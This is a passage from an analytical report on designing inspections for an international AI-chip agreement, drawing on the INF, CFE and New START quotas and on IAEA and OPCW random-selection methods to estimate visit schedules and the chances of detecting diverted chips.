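Travel arrangements can reveal the chosen site even if no one could have predicted the draw. If a visa application has to name the site, the host government knows weeks ahead. A flight to Columbus, Ohio, suggests a site in New Albany. Hotel bookings, hired drivers and requests for escorts also narrow the possibilities. So does equipment. If only some teams carry the tools for authenticating Google's chips, operators of Nvidia sites can guess that those teams aren't coming to them.

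Leaks have the same effect as cancelled visits. If a state has emptied four small sites and learns of half the visits early enough to return the missing chips, the chance of catching it under PPS falls from 27 to 14 percent. The alleged Supermicro scheme also relied on advance warning, since the defendants needed time to put stickers on their replicas before the inspectors came.

A warning helps a state less the farther away the missing chips are, since it has to bring back the same ones. With six hours' notice and trucks averaging 80 kilometres an hour, it could return chips from up to 480 kilometres away, and it wouldn't need to plug them in if inspectors accepted boxed chips as present. It couldn't bring them back by road from the other side of a large country in that time, so even imperfect secrecy limits where a state can hide them. Avellar and Grunewald leave open whether inspections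 of exported chips should be scheduled or unannounced. For a treaty between rivals, a scheduled visit to a named site would show little beyond the state's ability to move chips in time.

The best protection is probably to make the draw after the team has landed, so that nobody can leak the site beforehand. Every inspector would hold a visa valid for the whole country, every team would arrive at the same airport with the same equipment, and the draw would use the beacon value published an hour after landing. The team would tell the host where it was going only when it had to, and the ban on moving chips would start at that moment. The host would still get some notice, because the driver has to know the route and the operator has to find escorts. Cameras at the gates could cover those last hours, since any chips being returned to the site would have to pass them.

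## How many visits did arms control treaties allow?

The example country's limit of 20 visits a year is invented, but three arms control treaties set real limits. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) covered conventional forces, and New START capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In all three, the inspecting state chose the site and did not have to choose it at random, so we can't tell from the texts how likely a given base was to be visited.

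### The three quotas

The INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) gave each side 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for five more, 185 in all. Both sides had to destroy their missiles within the first three years, so later visits could do little more than confirm that old bases were still empty. Each side could also visit nearly every declared site once in a 60-day window soon after the treaty took effect. A full first round like that would take 100 visits in the example country, or five years of the ordinary quota.

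CFE set each state's quota of visits as a percentage of its declared objects of verification, which were typically regiments or brigades. The *Protocol on Inspection* set the rate at 20 percent within 120 days when the treaty took effect, 10 percent a year during the three years of weapons cuts, and 20 percent within 120 days again once the cuts were complete. After that, a state had to accept visits to 15 percent each year. A US government commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, explains that states needed fewer ordinary visits during the cuts because they could also watch weapons being destroyed, with no quota on those visits.

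New START allowed each side 18 visits a year. Ten were Type One visits, to bases with missiles, submarines or bombers in service. The other eight were Type Two visits, to places such as storage depots, repair plants and closed bases. The two types work like strata, and a chip agreement could likewise reserve some visits for warehouses and halls that a state had declared empty.

| | INF | CFE | New START |
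|---|---|---|---|
| Visits a year | 20, then 15, then 10 | 15 percent of declared objects in the long run | 18 |
| Notice before the team landed | 16 hours | 36 hours | 32 hours |
| When the team named the site | 4 to 24 hours after landing | After landing | Within 4 hours of landing |
| Time limit at the site | 24 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours (30 at air bases), plus the warhead count |
| What inspectors counted | Missiles, launchers and their support equipment | Tanks, other armoured vehicles, artillery, aircraft and helicopters | Missiles, launchers, bombers, and the warheads on one chosen missile |

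### Visits per site

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, counted 35 Russian sites open to inspection under New START. Eighteen visits a year would cover 51 percent of those sites, compared with 20 percent in the example country. START I, New START's predecessor, allowed 28 visits to 70 sites, or 40 percent. Admiral Mike Mullen, then the top US military officer, said that New START provided almost twice as many inspections per facility. Mullen's claim is true only if each Type One visit counts as two. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that a Type One visit combined two inspections that START I had kept separate, which might justify counting it twice.

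INF's coverage had no fixed value because its quota was a number of visits, not a percentage of sites, and the bases on the list were closing. CFE set its quota at 15 percent of declared objects, but inspecting states could use up to 23 percent of that quota for challenge visits to places the other side had not declared. If a state declared 100 objects, up to three of the 15 visits could be challenge visits. The host could refuse a challenge visit, but not a visit to a declared site.

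The next table applies these rates to the example country. Inspectors visit the five large sites every year and sample the other sites with probability proportional to size (PPS).

| Rule | Visits a year | Chance of a visit: medium site | Chance of a visit: small site | Chance of catching a state that empties four small sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFE rate, three visits used for challenges | 12 | 28% | 3.5% | 13% |
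| CFE rate | 15 | 40% | 5% | 19% |
| Example country | 20 | 60% | 7.5% | 27% |
| New START rate | 51 | 100% | 39% | 87% |

At New START's rate, inspectors could visit every large and medium site each year and still sample 31 of the 80 small ones. None of the three treaties had to cover so many places at that rate.

### One missile per base, and a number on each

New START inspections covered a large share of sites but sampled very little inside each one. At a missile or submarine base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, so they checked at most ten missiles a year. If 5 percent of a side's missiles carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks would find one 40 percent of the time. Over five years, the chance would rise to 92 percent. If that side had 400 missiles in service, the violation could be as small as 20 extra warheads, about 1 percent of the treaty's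 limit of 1,550, so slow detection was probably tolerable.

The rest of the inspection relied on a shared database. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier that its owner could not change. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, each side reported within five days when a missile went into or out of its launcher, and updated the whole database every six months. In what the analysis calls a spot check, inspectors at a base could read the identifiers of all the missiles in storage and of the one missile in service that they had chosen, and compare them with the database.

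Because the host did not know which base would be next, it had to keep the entries for all of them correct. An extra missile at a declared base would be an obvious violation if it had no number, and a copied number would conflict with the entry listing that number elsewhere. If inspectors read 60 identifiers at random in a year and all were correct, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the entries were wrong. The 95 percent figure is too high if the wrong entries are all at one or two bases, and the same problem arises with chips.

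New START is the closest precedent for checking chips by serial number, but it limited the number of missiles. A cheat would have wanted more missiles than it had declared, so a fake one would have gained it nothing. Under an agreement to keep chips at their declared sites, a cheat would want fewer chips in the building than on the list, and would need fakes to hide the gap.

Under New START, each side chose how to mark its own missiles and where inspectors stood to read the marks. If a missile was inside a canister or silo, inspectors read a copy of its number on the outside or nearby, much like the sticker on a server. The treaty froze movement to stop missiles from leaving a base after inspectors had named it, but a chip agreement would have to stop chips from coming back. New START gave the host up to 24 hours to bring the team to the site, long enough for trucks to return chips from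 1,900 kilometres away.

### Why negotiators capped visits

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the dispute as a warning for AI agreements. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections provided reassurance, but they also created opportunities for spying. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government would accept, not the results of technical calculations. The two sides also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

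Analysts sometimes tried to calculate a quota. *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation*, an American study written while that treaty was still being negotiated, used decision analysis to recommend how many visits each country should get. Calculations like those in the tables here can show what a given number of visits would detect, but each government still has to decide how much exposure it will accept in return for that detection.

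Secrecy affected how visits were conducted as well as how many were allowed. New START let the host cover the warheads before inspectors counted them. Inspectors could speak to base staff only through their escorts, and only the host could take photographs. Data center operators would want similar limits, for example on which screens and network cables inspectors could see.

Cost was also a factor, and one stated aim of New START was to make verification less costly than under START I. The host country paid for the inspectors' meals, lodging and transport, and could receive only one team at a time. Because there were fewer visits, inspectors had to do more on each one, so a Type One inspection combined two older types of inspection.

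Under INF and New START, each side had to accept as many visits as it could make, so a government that asked for more visits also had to admit more foreign officers to its own bases. Under CFE, which had many members, no state had to accept more than half of its yearly visits from any one other state.

### What a cap does to the draw

When visits are capped, a visit used for one purpose is not available for another. In the example country, visiting the five large sites uses a quarter of the 20 visits before any other sites are drawn. At CFE's rate, it would use a third.

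Follow-up visits count against the same quota. If inspectors return to two sites with unexplained mismatches, they have 13 visits left to draw instead of 15. A medium site's chance of a visit falls from 60 to 52 percent, and the chance of catching a state that has emptied four small sites falls from 27 to 24 percent. Inspectors might therefore be tempted not to follow up on a small mismatch. New START further restricted return visits by allowing a second Type One visit in the same year at no more than two bases. A chip agreement could avoid this conflict by not counting follow-ups to an unexplained mismatch against the quota, just as CFE did not count visits to watch the destruction of weapons.

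Under New START, if fewer than half of a base's land-based missiles were present, the inspection team could choose another site or go home without losing one of its ten visits. The thresholds were 30 percent for submarine missiles and 70 percent for bombers. Without a similar rule for data centers, a state could use up the inspectors' quota by removing most of a hall's chips, supposedly for repair, whenever a team came.

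A state can also count the visits it has received. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, a US State Department table, shows that by October 2012 the Americans had used nine of their ten Type One visits. The treaty year ran until February, so for the next three to four months Russia could expect at most one more visit of that kind across all its missile, submarine and bomber bases.

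Holding back some visits would reduce this problem, but a daily lottery would address it more thoroughly. Each day's draw would decide whether a team set out, with odds set to average 20 visits a year. The host could then never be sure that the year's visits were over. But the total would vary between about 12 and 28 in most years, and governments that could not agree on a number between three and seven would probably refuse an uncertain one.

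### What made low quotas tolerable

The United States and Russia collected most of their information about each other's weapons with satellites and other remote systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). Inspections confirmed the data the two sides had exchanged. The treaties forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide weapons from them, with some exceptions for normal operations.

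The INF Treaty went further and let each side ask, six times a year, for a clear satellite view of a base for certain longer-range mobile missiles. Within six hours, the host had to open the roofs of the launcher shelters and move the missiles outside. Doing the same at a data center would not be useful, because satellite images can show a hall and its cooling equipment but not whether the racks hold real chips.

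The weapons were also few and large. New START limited each side to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, while the example country has 5,000 times as many chips. CFE covered smaller, more numerous weapons and allowed each bloc 20,000 tanks, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022). Satellites still monitored those forces too.

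A few visits could still deter cheating because satellites did most of the monitoring. Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the New START talks, told senators that each side would know the other had "a significant capability to uncover discrepancies" between reports and reality, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. The record supports this view of the whole system, though it doesn't show how much the visits contributed. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems, including those of INF and New START. These systems detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted.

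A chip agreement would have to rely more on visits, because someone could remove a tenth of a large site's chips and the drop in power use would still be within the usual error of outside estimates.

### How the inspections ended

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended on schedule on 31 May 2001, according to International Information Programs, a US State Department office. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, and the evidence had to come from sources other than inspections. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

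CFE declined slowly. Russia stopped taking part in 2007 and formally withdrew in 2023, and NATO's members then suspended the treaty.

New START went without inspections for almost six of its 15 years. The United States and Russia stopped them in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic and never resumed them. The two countries extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). But in February 2023, President Vladimir Putin declared that Russia was suspending its participation, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet*. The treaty expired in February 2026.

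Such a gap in inspections would harm a chip agreement more than a missile treaty, because satellites could still watch missile silos but nobody would be checking the racks of chips. Return requests, in which owners send selected chips by courier, would be a useful backup because they could continue through a pandemic if a jointly staffed depot was already in the country. A government that wanted to leave the agreement could stop answering them, but its refusal would be visible within two days.

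### Continuous monitoring first?

In June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari drew a different lesson from the same history in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They used a database at Uppsala University in Sweden that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Two-country treaties had the parties inspect each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with more members used an international body's inspectors 47 percent of the time. Those bodies used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

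They conclude from this that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backstop. The monitoring would draw on power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and information that companies volunteer. Anomalies or a member's request would trigger visits, and the largest facilities would also get routine ones. Some anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because states have tended not to demand one when the suspected state had a powerful ally.

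The INF Treaty offers some support for combining permanent monitoring with short-notice visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that for 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Short-notice visits covered everywhere else. Since a few plants make nearly all advanced AI chips, monitors at their gates could likewise keep the register complete.

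The counts are limited as evidence, though, because they come from what negotiators wrote into treaties and don't show which methods caught cheating. International bodies may use more cameras because they have permanent staff and routine access to civilian plants. Military rivals seldom grant each other that kind of access.

The harder objection is that much of the monitoring equipment does not yet exist at scale. Baker argues that states first need to develop ways of checking AI hardware that protect secrets, resist tampering and are affordable. The data sources in the Uppsala proposal are easier to obtain, but they would miss a good deal, including boxed chips, which draw no power. If a state took 40,000 H100s from a large site, the site's load would fall by about 48 megawatts, but the operator could hide the drop by running heaters.

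The proposal also includes no random visits. In the example country, the five largest sites would get routine inspections, while the other 95, with half the chips, would get a visit only after an alarm or a request. A state that learned to avoid setting off the alarms at one site could do the same at all 80 small sites. Even four random visits a year would leave it unsure whether the method had worked, and would let inspectors test the monitors.

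Baker advises building an incomplete system early, with enough legal authority to close its gaps once governments want to. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar when they accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before extending inspections to long-range ones. Visits suit that first stage because a team needs little more than a rack map, a list of serial numbers and permission to enter.

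## How do nuclear and chemical inspectorates choose sites at random?

Under the three treaties, the inspecting state chose the site. The IAEA, which checks nuclear plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks chemical plants, choose sites partly at random. Both deal mainly with civilian companies, as a chip inspectorate would, and both have used random selection long enough to run into its practical problems.

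### From a calendar to integrated safeguards

For decades, the IAEA ran safeguards inspections at regular intervals to check that nuclear material stayed in civilian use. The intervals depended on how quickly a state could turn the material into a bomb. Inspectors checked separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium about once a month, spent reactor fuel every three months and low-enriched uranium once a year, so operators could predict most visits. Inspectors also concentrated on declared sites, and Baker finds that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite regular inspections.

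Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that requires participating states to report more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts, and to open more places to inspectors. These extra visits, called complementary access, take place within 24 hours of a request and sometimes within two hours, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. Inspectors made 183 of them in 2018, about 6 percent of that year's 3,011 field verifications.

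If the agency then finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Only a state with that conclusion qualifies for integrated safeguards, which the IAEA adopted in 2002. Inspectors make fewer routine visits in these states, and they make some of the rest at random, with short notice or none. The IAEA reasons that a state that diverted spent fuel would need a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. If the agency is confident that no hidden plant exists, it can check spent fuel once a year instead of every three months.

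For 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for only 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. That year inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 190 states, an average of a little over two per location. The 2018 figures were almost the same, although the amount of nuclear material under safeguards has kept growing.

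A chip agreement could copy only part of this bargain. Inspectors have more time to detect a theft of spent fuel if they know the state has no reprocessing plant, because the fuel cannot be made into a weapon without one. A diverted H100 needs only power, cooling and a network connection, which any ordinary data center has. So even a chip register with no discrepancies from the factory onwards would not justify much longer gaps between visits.

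### A sealed mailbox in South Carolina

A fuel fabrication plant takes in cylinders of uranium hexafluoride and ships out fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a reactor. A yearly inventory shows what is in the plant that day but misses most of the material that passed through during the year. Short-notice random inspections can check this flow without stationing inspectors at the plant.

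Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues (1994), in *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification*, set three conditions for using a random sample to draw conclusions about everything that passed through a facility. Every item must be available for selection. The operator must declare each item's contents before knowing which items inspectors will check, and must not be able to alter an item between its selection and the check.

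To meet the second condition, the IAEA used a "mailbox" at Westinghouse's fuel plant in Columbia, South Carolina, in 1993. This was a desktop computer sealed in an aluminium case, with the keyboard locked inside and openings only for cables and a floppy disk drive. Each working day, staff inserted a disk listing the cylinders that had arrived and the assemblies they had finished, packed or shipped. The computer dated each entry, and staff also faxed the data to Vienna. Over six months the mailbox recorded about 2,700 transactions involving roughly 1,000 assemblies. Today the operator could send the inspectorate a hash of each day's file instead.

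Between March and August, inspectors arrived eight times without warning. They unsealed the case, copied the entries made since their last visit, and picked items at random from those that should still have been there. On average, the plant held about 160 assemblies, about 24 of them recent enough to count for the test. Inspectors measured about five of these 24 with radiation detectors.

Whether measuring about 40 of 1,000 assemblies is enough depends on how the operator cheats. If one assembly in ten had contained less uranium than declared, 40 reliable measurements would have had a 98.5 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If the operator had falsified only one day's output, and those assemblies had stayed for a week, inspectors would have had only about a 27 percent chance of visiting during that week. Days play the same role here as sites in the example country, so only more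 visits help against cheating on a single day.

The test assumed that assemblies would stay in the plant for at least seven days after production, later reduced to four, but about a fifth of those packed during the trial had stayed four days or fewer. Fishbone and colleagues attributed this to the plant's operational needs. An operator who wanted to cheat could ship the doctored assemblies first. The mailbox, the plant's own lists and the items on the floor also did not always agree. Some discrepancies came from data errors and others from items moving during the visit, and inspectors had to go through source documents to understand them.

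Fishbone and colleagues concluded that the unannounced visits and the mailbox were both practical at a large plant. They did not test whether inspectors would detect cheating, because nobody was trying to cheat. The IAEA has since made such inspections routine at some low-enriched fuel plants, including Japan's.

### Two hours at an enrichment plant

The mailbox idea came from earlier work on enrichment plants, where thousands of centrifuges in linked groups, called cascades, raise the share of fissile uranium. Inspectors need to know that nobody is using the cascades to make bomb-grade material, while operators want to keep the centrifuge design secret. In the early 1980s the countries with centrifuge technology and the IAEA agreed on limited-frequency unannounced access, which lets inspectors enter the cascade halls within two hours of asking, usually 4 to 12 times a year at plants of moderate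 size.

Two hours' notice is a compromise that gives the operator time to cover sensitive equipment, but probably not to reconnect the pipes of a cascade and remove the evidence. Notice for a data center could likewise depend on how long the violation takes to undo. In two hours, trucks could return missing chips from up to 160 kilometres away.

### Planning by state, and the complaint about it

The IAEA now plans its work for each state as a whole. It used to apply the same checklist to every facility of a given type. Its analysts identify the ways a state could acquire enough material for a bomb, such as diverting fuel from a reactor or building a hidden enrichment plant. They then assign visits to cover the more plausible ones, so two states with identical reactors can get different numbers of visits.

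Russia led the objections from 2012. Critics complained that they could not see how the agency weighed one state's routes against another's, and feared that politics or tips from rival intelligence services would influence inspectors. Some also suspected that the agency was giving itself powers that states had never granted.

In reports to its governing board in 2013 and 2014, the agency replied that every state goes through the same process, that the new planning creates no new legal rights, and that differences between states come from six objective factors. These include the type of safeguards agreement, the size and type of the state's nuclear industry, how far the state cooperates, and the agency's past experience there. The agency answered the legal complaint better than the one about secrecy, because a factor such as cooperation takes judgement to apply, and a state that sees only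 its own plan cannot check whether its neighbour got the same treatment.

### Drawing 137 chemical plants out of 4,441

The OPCW publishes its formula, so any member state can work out its own odds. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Those in Schedule 1 have little or no peaceful use, those in Schedule 2 have some legitimate uses, and industry makes those in Schedule 3 in large quantities. Thousands of other plants make ordinary organic chemicals, such as drugs, pesticides or plastics, and some of them could switch to weapons. The budget fixes the number of visits to each group in advance, which makes the groups strata. OPCW (2025) gives the results for 2024:

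| Type of site | Open to inspection | Visited in 2024 | Share visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Ordinary organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

At that rate, an ordinary plant can expect a visit about once in 32 years.

When the OPCW began inspecting ordinary chemical plants in 2000, it used two-stage sampling, drawing a country first, with equal chances for all, and then a plant in that country. The first stage was poorly designed, because a country's only plant was a thousand times as likely to be picked as any one plant in a country with a thousand. In 2008 the OPCW replaced this method with a single draw of plants, in which each plant's odds depend on both its country and the plant itself (Gulay and Forman, 2015, *Data Analytics and the CWC*).

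The current version took effect in 2012. OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011) sets it out in full. Each plant site gets a relevance score:

score = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

N is the number of plants on the site that make organic chemicals. M is 3 for a yearly output between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes and 1 for anything smaller or larger. G is 1, 3 or 7 depending on the product, and drugs and pesticides get a 7. P is 7 if any plant makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are found in many chemical weapons, and 1 otherwise. A is 1 unless inspectors have visited in the past ten years, in which case it is the number of years since the visit divided by ten. A single plant that makes 5,000 tonnes a year of a phosphorus pesticide scores 147, while one that makes 50,000 tonnes a year of a simple alcohol scores 1. Size matters much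 less here than in a PPS draw, because the largest plants are not the most likely to make weapons.

The OPCW then sorts each country's unvisited sites into thirds by score and combines the top thirds of all countries into pool A, the middle thirds into pool B and the bottom thirds into pool C. Sites it has already visited go into pool D. After setting aside some visits for pool D (20 percent in 2015), it assigns 85 percent of the remaining visits to pool A, 10 percent to B and 5 percent to C. Pools A, B and C are roughly the same size, so an average site in pool A is about 17 times as likely to be visited as one in pool C.

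Within a pool, half of a site's chance depends on geography and half on its score. If country i has n_i sites in the pool and their scores add up to S_i, the country gets

geographic points: 1 + √n_i / 2

technical points: 1 + √S_i / 2

A country's chance of selection in each draw is the average of its share of all countries' geographic points and its share of their technical points. The part from geographic points is split equally among the country's sites, and the part from technical points is split in proportion to the sites' scores. Geographic points rise with the square root of a country's number of sites, and the square root has the same effect here as in Press's rule for airport searches. A country with 400 sites in the pool gets 11 geographic points, and a country with four gets two. Counting only geographic points, each site in the country with four is therefore about 18 times as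 likely to be selected as each site in the country with 400.

A country doesn't have to accept more than three visits a year plus 5 percent of the number of Schedule 3 and ordinary sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20 visits to both kinds of site combined. A country with 100 such sites gets at most eight visits a year, and any country with 340 or more gets at most 20.

Before the draw, staff check the declarations, run several simulations to see how the visits would fall across pools and regions, and correct the data. They then freeze the data, and the Director-General runs the program. Gulay and Forman's outline includes no seed that member states could use to repeat the draw, so states have to trust the OPCW's staff. A treaty between rivals would need the public seeds described earlier and a rule to freeze the data before any simulations.

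### What the weights achieved

The OPCW expected the 2012 method to send 54 percent of ordinary-plant visits to sites with scores of 100 or more. In the selection for 2022, these sites received 40 percent of visits but made up only 22 percent of the sites open to inspection, according to OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023). A high-scoring site was therefore about 2.4 times as likely to be visited as a lower-scoring one. Nobody has published whether inspectors found more problems at high-scoring sites.

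Nearly all of the targeting came from the pools. Within pool A, the score made almost no difference. Sites with scores below 10 made up 14 percent of that pool in 2022 but received 25 percent of its visits. This is probably because a site's pool depends only on how it ranks within its own country, so a country with three low-scoring plants still has one in its top third, and the square root then favours that country.

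The cap also made visits less proportional to the number of sites in each country. In the raw draw for 2022, the correlation between a country's number of sites and its number of visits was 0.98. It fell to 0.89 after the OPCW moved visits above the cap to other countries. Asian states had 59 percent of the sites but received 51 percent of the visits.

Policy guidelines give priority to unvisited sites, and most countries are running out of them. In each pool, three quarters of the countries had three or fewer left in 2022, and the OPCW expected that four or five countries would soon have most of the remaining unvisited sites. Those are the countries where the cap binds. The method is also still officially interim. The convention says that proposals by member states should influence the selection, but the members have never agreed how.

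The visits mostly improve states' declarations. Of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, 11 raised issues that needed further attention, while 108 led inspectors to recommend that the state add information to its declarations. Three visits to ordinary plants went to sites that were not subject to inspection, because of errors in the declarations.

Random selection from declared sites could not have exposed the parts of Syria's chemical weapons programme that it had not declared. The OPCW verified in January 2016 that Syria had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. By the end of 2024, Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and six chemical agents. At that point, 19 of the 26 questions raised by inspectors were still open. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspect site, but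 none had done so by autumn 2025, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference.

### What carries over to data centers

Chips are easier to count than what nuclear and chemical inspectors usually check. Uranium powder and gas have to be weighed, with some error each time. A chemical plant has nothing to count, so inspectors judge whether its equipment and records fit the declaration. A numbered chip is more like a fuel assembly, which is either there or not. But uranium and weapons chemicals leave traces. Inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a Syrian research centre in 2018, and Syria had still not explained it by the end of 2024. A rack that spent six months in a secret building and came back the day before a visit would carry no such trace.

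The OPCW's notice period would be far too long for inspecting AI chips. Its inspectors must announce visits to ordinary plants at least 120 hours ahead. That matters little for a chemical reactor bolted to the floor, but a truck could bring chips back from anywhere in the country in that time. The OPCW's reluctance to return to a site soon after a visit would also be a mistake, because a full hall can be half emptied within a month.

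The mailbox would transfer well to data centers. With a register 90 days old, 300 checks in an honest country have a 28 percent chance of turning up an innocent mismatch. If operators logged every replacement within a day, as Westinghouse mostly did, that chance would fall below half a percent. An operator with a missing chip could no longer say that it had left last week unless the removal was already in the log.

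Checking chip movements through visits would take many more of them. The MIRI draft's 14 days' notice before chips move gives inspectors a window like the one at Columbia, but inspectors visited that single plant eight times in six months. In the example country, a large site gets one visit a year, so the chance of a visit in a given 14-day window is about 4 percent. A small site has a 7.5 percent chance of a visit in a year, so its chance in the same window is about 0.3 percent. Cameras at the gates would have to check most movements, and inspectors would visit to test whether the cameras and the log agree.

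The OPCW's cap would make cheating at small sites hard to detect. The example country, which has 100 sites, would receive at most eight visits a year. Five would go to the large sites, leaving three for the other 95. If inspectors drew those three with probability proportional to size (PPS), each small site would have a 1.5 percent chance of a visit. A state that emptied four small sites would then have about a 6 percent chance of being caught, compared with 27 percent under 20 visits. The IAEA's average of two visits per location is closer to the rate needed for inspecting chips, and states accept it for civilian plants.

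An agreement limited to checking chips could pay ordinary inspectors' wages, because a trained technician can find a numbered chip in a rack and check its signature. An inspectorate that had to judge what a model could do would struggle to hire. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who build leading AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

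## How should visits be spread over the years as new data centers open?

A chip inspectorate has to decide how soon to return to a data center it has just checked, while new sites open and old ones grow. It can't wait years to go back, the way the OPCW can with a chemical plant.

### Schedules for 80 small sites

The schedule matters most for the small sites. Inspectors visit the example country's five large sites every year and each medium site in most years, but they make only about six visits a year across the 80 small sites.

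A fixed rotation would take inspectors to all 80 small sites in a little over 13 years. However, the operator of a site they had just visited would know that the next visit was 13 years off, so the state could empty the site the next day. If inspectors make a fresh draw every year instead, each small site has a 7.5 percent chance of a visit that year, regardless of past visits. Any site could then be visited in any year, but many go unvisited for years by chance. After five years, 68 percent of the small sites have had no visit, after 13 years 36 percent, and after 30 years almost 10 percent.

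A mixed schedule raises a site's chance of a visit the longer it has waited and never lets that chance fall to zero. If the chance is 3 percent in the first year after a visit and rises by half a percentage point each year after that, the schedule uses just under six visits a year in the long run. A simpler mix would assign five visits a year at random and send the sixth to the site that has waited longest, so no site would wait more than about 28 years.

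| Schedule | Chance of a visit in the year after a visit | Sites with no visit in a five-year period | Sites with no visit in a 13-year period | Chance of a visit within five years to a site emptied just after one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation | 0% | 63% | 3% | 0% |
| Fresh draw every year | 7.5% | 68% | 36% | 32% |
| Chance rises from 3 percent | 3% | 65% | 27% | 18% |
| Five by lot, one to the longest wait | 6% | 67% | 32% | 28% |

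A state that knows the schedule will take chips from a site that inspectors have just left, so the last column matters most for deterrence. The fresh draw does best there, and the rising chance makes up for its weak start only after about 19 years. Reserving one visit for the building that has waited longest reduces deterrence only a little and guarantees that inspectors eventually see every building. The state can predict that visit, though, so it would reveal missing chips only if the state couldn't return them beforehand.

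### How long a loss can go unnoticed

Time to detection is the time from the removal of the chips to the visit that finds them missing. With a fresh draw each year, it averages about 13 years at a small site and 20 months at a medium one. These figures assume that inspectors always notice a loss once inside. If they notice it half the time, the average at a small site doubles to about 27 years.

Whether that is too slow depends on what the inspectors are trying to prevent. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study of nuclear plants for the European Commission, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) distinguish between detecting a violation as early as possible and detecting it within a critical time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines the critical time as the longest inspectors can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to meet its objectives. *Imperfect inspection games over time*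 instead assumes that the harm grows in proportion to the delay. That assumption fits a state that diverts chips to run finished models, since each month gives it more computing. A critical time fits a secret training run better, because inspectors can't stop the run if they discover it after it has ended.

According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, when the IAEA estimates how quickly a state could turn diverted material into a bomb, it assumes the state has already built and tested the secret plants it would need. The equivalent assumption for chips is that a secret data hall already has its power and cooling ready.

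Chips could start running in such a hall quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that CoreWeave, a chip rental company, needed about three months to get new hardware earning money in May 2025, and only weeks by late 2025. A state moving used racks in secret might be slower. If it needed a month to get them running and three months for the training run, both guesses, inspectors would have four months to notice.

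A large site visited once a year on a random date has about a one in three chance of a visit within a given four months. The chance is about 20 percent for a medium site and 2.5 percent for a small one. Three visits a year on independent random dates would raise a large site's chance to 70 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take eight visits a year to each large site, or 40 a year for the five large sites alone.

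Visits therefore can't meet a four-month deadline within the example country's quota. Return requests could come much closer to meeting it. If the state couldn't retrieve its 40,000 missing chips in time, 300 requests every four months would have a 95 percent chance of exposing the loss, and they would involve fewer than one chip in 4,000 over the year. The state could retrieve chips hidden within a few hours' drive, so the inspectorate would need cameras at the gates to detect those.

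### All at once or through the year

Inspectors could make all 20 visits in one week. If they always chose the first week of March, a state could remove chips in the second week, use them for 11 months and return them before the next inspection. Choosing the week at random and keeping it secret would prevent that. If a state emptied four small sites for four months, inspectors would then have about a 9 percent chance of detecting it, close to the 10 percent chance with visits scattered over the year.

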